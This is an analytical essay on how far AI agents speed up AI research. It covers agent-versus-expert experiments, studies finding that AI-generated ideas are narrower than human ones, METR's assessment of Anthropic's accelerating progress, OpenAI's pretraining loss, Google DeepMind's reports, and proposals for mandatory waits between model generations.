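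The agents' best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on a test the agents had not seen, and worked on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

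The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them. The agents' score is also the best of about 150, which makes it too high on average. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied in a bell curve around the true value, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chance cannot explain the whole result, because the winning methods also worked on the unseen test. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

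### Why the results differ

Differences between models explain only part of the contrast. The agents that failed the shadow evaluations and those that beat the researchers' ideas on alignment both ran on Opus 4.8. That model also scored 0.84 on *TasteVal*, close to the best expert's score.

| Test | Model | How the agent learned whether an idea worked | Standard for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
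| Shadow evaluations | Opus 4.8 | Its own experiments and AI reviews | Papers at a leading conference | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Epoch AI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Scores from training runs | A successful published method | 15% of the gain |
| Alignment failures | Opus 4.8 | Score after about half an hour of training | Best untested human idea | Better on all seven problems |
| *TasteVal* | Opus 4.8 | Score within about ten minutes of an experiment | Best expert attempt | 0.84 times as efficient |
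| *TasteVal* | Opus 5.5 | Score within about ten minutes of an experiment | Best expert attempt | 2.3 times as efficient |

A clear score helps an agent decide when to give up on an idea. In the alignment study, an agent could see at once that another method now scored higher than its own. An agent writing a paper had only a list of criticisms and had to decide which were serious enough to justify starting again.

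Jaffe and Sherburn measured the effect of the score by hiding it on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with the experts was also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the results suggest that a clear score roughly doubles how efficiently a model uses computing power.

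The separate coding agent seems to matter less. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code, it scored 0.80 instead of 0.84, a difference well within the margin of error. The human experts might have found the arrangement harder, since they couldn't read the code, but nobody tested them without the agent.

A clear score wasn't enough for agents to succeed in Epoch AI's test, which gave them 75 times as much computing as *TasteVal* but required them to find something new. Jaffe and Sherburn set problems that did not require this. They used an AI model to classify 540 of the AI systems' solutions, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. A check of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs also found none. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% changed a known method in an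 important way.

The AI company Prime Intellect found the same pattern when it had agents work on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun without internet access. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents produced a fundamentally new method. AI can therefore speed up research considerably by using known methods well, at least where tests are quick. These experiments give much less reason to expect AI to replace a paradigm.

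### Would AI escape old paradigms or entrench them?

An AI system could lack a scientist's loyalty to earlier work and still keep choosing the same familiar ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for this pattern in 219,655 research ideas from 12 fields. They gave AI systems five related papers at a time and asked for a new idea. Most could also search for other papers.

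Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for human papers. They measured the distance between two ideas as

d = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists. The distance is zero if the lists point in the same direction. AI ideas in the same area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers. They were also closer to the five starting papers, at 0.322, than later human papers that cited at least one of those five, at 0.410. Mathematics was the only field in which AI ideas were not more alike than human ones.

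About 90% of the AI ideas introduced a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new question. Most human papers probably also apply new methods to old questions, so these figures are hard to judge without the equivalent figures for people. But they fit the shadow evaluations, in which agents handled the methods well but struggled to rethink the problem.

Four of the five language models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was much stronger but produced the narrowest range of ideas, so better models alone may not solve the problem. However, GPT-5.4's ideas resembled papers that received about as many citations as the human papers used for comparison, so a narrow range did not mean a poor choice of topic.

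One of Tang and Yang's measures would also give low scores to the ideas that matter most for changing a paradigm. They checked how many of the following year's most popular keywords appeared in the ideas, and found that AI ideas covered 28.5% and human papers 36.5%. An idea that broke with its field would contain few of those keywords, because most researchers would still be working within the old paradigm.

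*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) went further and let agents choose their own topics. Two AI reviewers rated the five resulting papers highly for correctness but lower for novelty and for how widely the results applied. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that readers could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Agents that choose questions like these will make few mistakes but discover little that is surprising.

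These results support Trammell's worry that a large team of AI researchers would think too much alike. Mixing models helps somewhat, since ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. A developer could also give each agent different papers to read. An agent that started from another field's literature might contribute as outsiders do when they enter a subfield after a leading biologist dies. Tang and Yang did not test this, because they took each set of starting papers from a single research area.

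In the alignment study, agents that explored a wider range of methods did not get better scores. Copies of one model may therefore do very well while the existing approach can still be improved, then all get stuck when it can't. The evidence so far suggests that current AI systems would extend old paradigms more than replace them, unless people deliberately made the systems more varied.

### How quickly such tests go out of date

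Two earlier experiments show why none of these results should be treated as a lasting limit. In RE-Bench, an older test by METR, human experts and AI agents worked on the same machine learning problems. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but people scored slightly higher with eight hours and twice as high as the best agent with 32. Agents tried ideas more than ten times as fast as people but gained less from extra time. In *TasteVal*, the best model now beats human experts in runs that can last five days.

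METR's 2025 trial of software developers measured how much AI helped people, rather than how well it worked alone. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR later repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the results now pointed towards a speed-up but were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. This probably made AI look less useful than it was, because the missing tasks were likely to be the ones where it helped most. The original result is therefore out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still a good reason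 to be cautious when company staff estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

### Large teams inside a company

An AI company can spend much more on a problem than these tests allowed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at public prices. Over six days that is $14,400, nearly five times the budget in the shadow evaluations. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

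A company could also make many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt in 50 produced a valuable result, and the attempts were independent, 150 attempts would have a

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of producing at least one. At about $1,200 each, the use of the model would cost $180,000, although the experiments would cost extra. But copies of one model might all make the same mistake, in which case the extra attempts would add little. The company would also have to recognise the good result. The AI reviewer rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, but since both were poor, this doesn't show whether it would have accepted a good one.

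Success in the tests may not carry over to a large company either. In *TasteVal*, each researcher ran one experiment at a time on one chip, so the score doesn't measure how well a model would coordinate thousands of experiments or choose a method for a model that takes months to train. In the alignment study, most teams had five agents and those working on larger models had 12, far fewer than the 200,000 artificial researchers in Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment.

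Companies also don't need agents that can manage a whole project alone. A person who read the AI reviews on the second day of a shadow evaluation could have told the agent to start again, which might have saved most of a week. This would take little of a researcher's time, and the agent would still do the engineering. A model could therefore fail these tests and still greatly speed up a company's research, as long as the company had enough people to notice when its agents were going wrong.

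## Measurements from inside AI companies

A company that builds AI can directly measure whether its systems are improving faster than before, while tests and economic models can only estimate this. Outsiders seldom see the company's records. The largest exception so far is an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work with the company's data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees.

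### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

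Anthropic had earlier put the increase at 1.7 times in a technical document on its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. People who follow only released models therefore learn about a change of pace late.

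METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it calls this number very uncertain. Take the old pace as 1. The increase is then 0.9, of which AI supplies 0.72 and other causes 0.18. Without AI the company would be moving at a pace of 1.18, so AI makes its progress about

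1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

times as fast. If the 80% is right, the ends of the statistical interval give 1.4 and 2.1.

Checking the 80% figure would require running Anthropic for a year without AI, which nobody can do. Better training methods are an obvious alternative explanation to AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but thinks AI's contribution has grown since then.

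The assessment also bears on the testing bottleneck. METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and saw no evidence of one that would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The conclusion also covers only one year, and a company with enough chips for all its experiments in 2027 could run short in 2029.

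METR gives several reasons why its main estimate might be wrong. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

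Readers can't weigh most of these points for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

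The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, although they give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its staff disagreed about the hidden evidence. But thezvi reports that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. They revised their views against their own predictions, so they deserve somewhat more trust than if they had found what they expected.

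### Why 45, 12 and 2 can describe the same company

Three figures for how much AI has changed work at Anthropic differ enormously.

| Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day | More than 45 times | 2024 |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Working without AI |
| Growth of the capability index | 1.9 times as fast | Before October 2025 |

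The code figure comes from Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 and covers the third quarter. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. The baselines differ, but if the counts are roughly comparable, code output rose more than fivefold in three months. Research output surely did not rise that much. Engineers who can get code with almost no effort probably ask for a lot that they would not have bothered to write before.

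Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless thinks that code output is informative. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. If code became free, researchers could spend all their time on the other half and finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. An eightfold rise is impossible on these assumptions, so researchers must have found ways to use more code in each project. In a common economic model that allows this, research output rises with the square root of code output, which gives

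√8 ≈ 2.8

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieved. This holds only if each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. One commenter on Kwa's LessWrong post described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones no more often, which would mean that most of the extra code goes into ideas that fail.

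The square root of 45 is 6.7, well short of the 12 that employees reported. AI may help them with much more than coding, or they may overestimate its help. Their answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence because people gave them little thought. In METR's earlier trial, programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that trial. In another review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

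Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter reading of such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring and without using AI. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely. By the same standard, a twelvefold gain would be equivalent to the staff doing a year of work without AI every month.

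OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough, because a team that loses colleagues also loses what they know, and staff at another company might answer differently. But it is much closer to METR's estimate for the whole of Anthropic than to a factor of 12.

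Even if 12 were accurate, capability would not improve 12 times as fast, because research also needs computing. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in the cautious version of Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, twelve times as much labour gives 12^(1/3), or 2.3 times as much effort. Suppose also that algorithms drive half of AI progress, that they improve in proportion to this effort, and that more training computing drives the other half at its old pace. Overall progress is then

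0.5 + 0.5 × 2.3 ≈ 1.65

times as fast, almost exactly the effect of AI implied by METR's figures.

The match is partly luck, because very different gains in labour fit METR's range of 1.3 to 3. With a labour share of one half, a twelvefold gain would make progress 2.2 times as fast, and a fourfold gain 1.5 times as fast. We therefore can't tell from the measured pace of progress whether employees exaggerate. They need not be exaggerating wildly, though, because other inputs can limit how much even a very large gain in labour speeds up progress.

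As improvements get harder to find, diminishing returns absorb more of the productivity gain. Some of the latest gain may also appear only in later models, because most of the models in METR's comparison came out of work done with weaker help. A few months earlier, when employees were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported a gain about half as large. The threshold for a self-sustaining loop is a 15% rise in productivity per index point. Taken at face value, a doubling of productivity would pass it if the models had gained fewer than five points in the meantime, but employees' productivity is only one part of research effort.

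The change is also larger than it looks on the index, because about 6.5 points correspond to 2.7 times as much training computing. A company that used to gain 13 points a year was making progress worth a sevenfold increase in computing. At twice that pace, it gains 26 points a year, worth a 55-fold increase, so doubling the pace on this scale is a much larger change than doubling output.

OpenAI's records show which steps AI does not yet speed up. By October, OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers credited every core idea they named to a person, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes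 de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

These success rates may partly reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks that, more importantly, they show that the length of task OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. Naam's reading strengthens METR's own worry about an index of easily checked tasks.

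When AI helps more with the easy steps, other parts of the research also account for a larger share of the delay. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, as Amdahl's law implies. It also expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease. Its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), they also had more computing power by then. The record does not show how many of the extra experiments were due to the agents.

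### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI also tracks how well its models predict text before they receive any further training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released figures going back to GPT-3.5. The measure is the loss on code from OpenAI's own projects that the models did not see in training. If a text has n tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, the loss is

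L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the right token a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40%. The model that began solving famous open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

METR analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). It calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In these laws the loss has a floor E, which no model can go below because some of the text is unpredictable:

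L = E + k × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and k and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. For example, if the floor were 0.5, the starting loss were 0.9 and the part above the floor shrank by 20% a year, the loss would fall by 0.08 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.051 in the third. A faster fall would require either much faster growth in C or methods that improve the whole relationship between C and loss.

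The sevenfold acceleration overstates how much faster OpenAI's AI is improving. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models became far more capable over that period, mostly through post-training and step-by-step reasoning, which this measure does not capture. Much of the sevenfold increase therefore comes from comparing 2026 with a period when OpenAI was making progress in ways the loss doesn't measure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, which is based on test results, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024.

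OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss mainly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Neither problem would easily explain a steep fall among recent models tested in the same way.

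Pachocki expects AI to matter more soon. He argues that deep learning researchers, like mathematicians, have often missed simple ideas for years, and that AI could find many of them in quick succession as early as 2027. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than three quarters of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's contribution. The company also consulted 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with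 0.091 before.

The later rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, but the company could not rule out chance because it had only about six months of later results. This does not show that the rate stayed the same. The bottom of METR's range for Anthropic is also 1.3 times. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to greater investment and more computing.

At the end of November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped the company develop better models faster, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. The October report gives a different impression, but he may have had newer models in mind, and AI can help with many tasks without the effect standing out in an index. The report is still the better evidence for the period it covers, because Kavukcuoglu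 gave no figures and was explaining in public why Google had caught up with its rivals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Index of test results | Loss before further training | Index of 92 tests |
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since early 2026 | Since April 2026 |
| Recent pace relative to earlier pace | 1.9 times | About 7 times | 1.3 times, could be chance |
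| Main cause suggested | Use of AI in research | Research and computing investment | Investment and computing, for Argon |

These ratios are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI's figure covers one stage of training, while the indexes also reflect everything done to a model afterwards. The baseline periods also differ. METR's results suggest that Anthropic sped up in late 2025. If Google DeepMind also sped up then, its baseline period would already include part of the acceleration, and its ratio would be too low. Including unreleased models raised Anthropic's ratio from 1.7 to 1.9, and the other companies may not count theirs in the same way.

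Microsoft made a closer comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, split into tokens the same way. It got a loss of 0.819, near that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares two models at one moment, so to compare the companies' acceleration, each would have to publish such scores for several years of models.

### Delay by choice

These companies can wait before using a newly trained model. On 12 September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, Amodei called on AI developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

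Such a wait would be an institutional delay that faster thinking could not shorten. If every generation had to observe it, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, each cycle takes 0.3 years and a small gain grows tenfold in a year. Adding 75 days to each cycle would reduce that growth to about fourfold. The rule would hardly affect a company with yearly cycles, but it would matter more as the other steps became faster.

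Anthropic may already be near the point where a legally required 60-day wait after each "much stronger" model would slow it down. Its three unreleased models finished training about six weeks apart on average, so the wait after each could have delayed the next. However, the training runs may have overlapped, and a small improvement might not count as "much stronger". A company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, or make up for the wait with larger jumps between generations. The law would need to limit the total improvement since the last full test, not just the improvement from one model to the next.

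Sixty to 90 days may not be long enough. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, even with unusual access and extensive help from the company's staff. It dealt mainly with the pace of progress, and METR was still unsure about bottlenecks at the end. Anthropic finished training at least one more model during the assessment. Testers who knew the company's systems well might work faster, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after months of use.

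Pachocki suggests that AI companies agree on a first limit, measured partly by loss, and not cross it until they reach a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects important new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and doubts that safety research will move fast enough to let AI progress accelerate as much as it could. This plan would guarantee more progress on safety than a delay of a fixed number of days, but its length would be unknown in advance. A limit on loss alone would also miss improvements from later training, which produced most of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025.

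OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its security and monitoring, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It still released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A two-week pause is too short to change the pace of a year's development, and a company that holds back one large run can use the chips for smaller ones.

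The main practical objection to slowing down is competition. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and a country that makes its companies wait may worry about companies abroad. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with the September call for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, but thezvi notes that Anthropic says in its own share prospectus that the call does not describe its timetable for developing or releasing models. Critics found it contradictory that a company asking for a slower pace had doubled its own. The contradiction is less serious if Amodei is right that no company can safely slow down alone, but every company would then also have a reason to keep going until a law applies to all of them.

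David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. This is a reasonable worry about mandatory assessments and resident evaluators, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is a weaker objection to the wait, which would hurt the companies with the strongest models most and give the others time to catch up.

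Companies that agree to a delay that no law requires may also be acting illegally. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A government could remove that risk by requiring the delay, but if the legislature took a year to pass the law, at Anthropic's recent rate the law would apply to models several generations newer than those debated.
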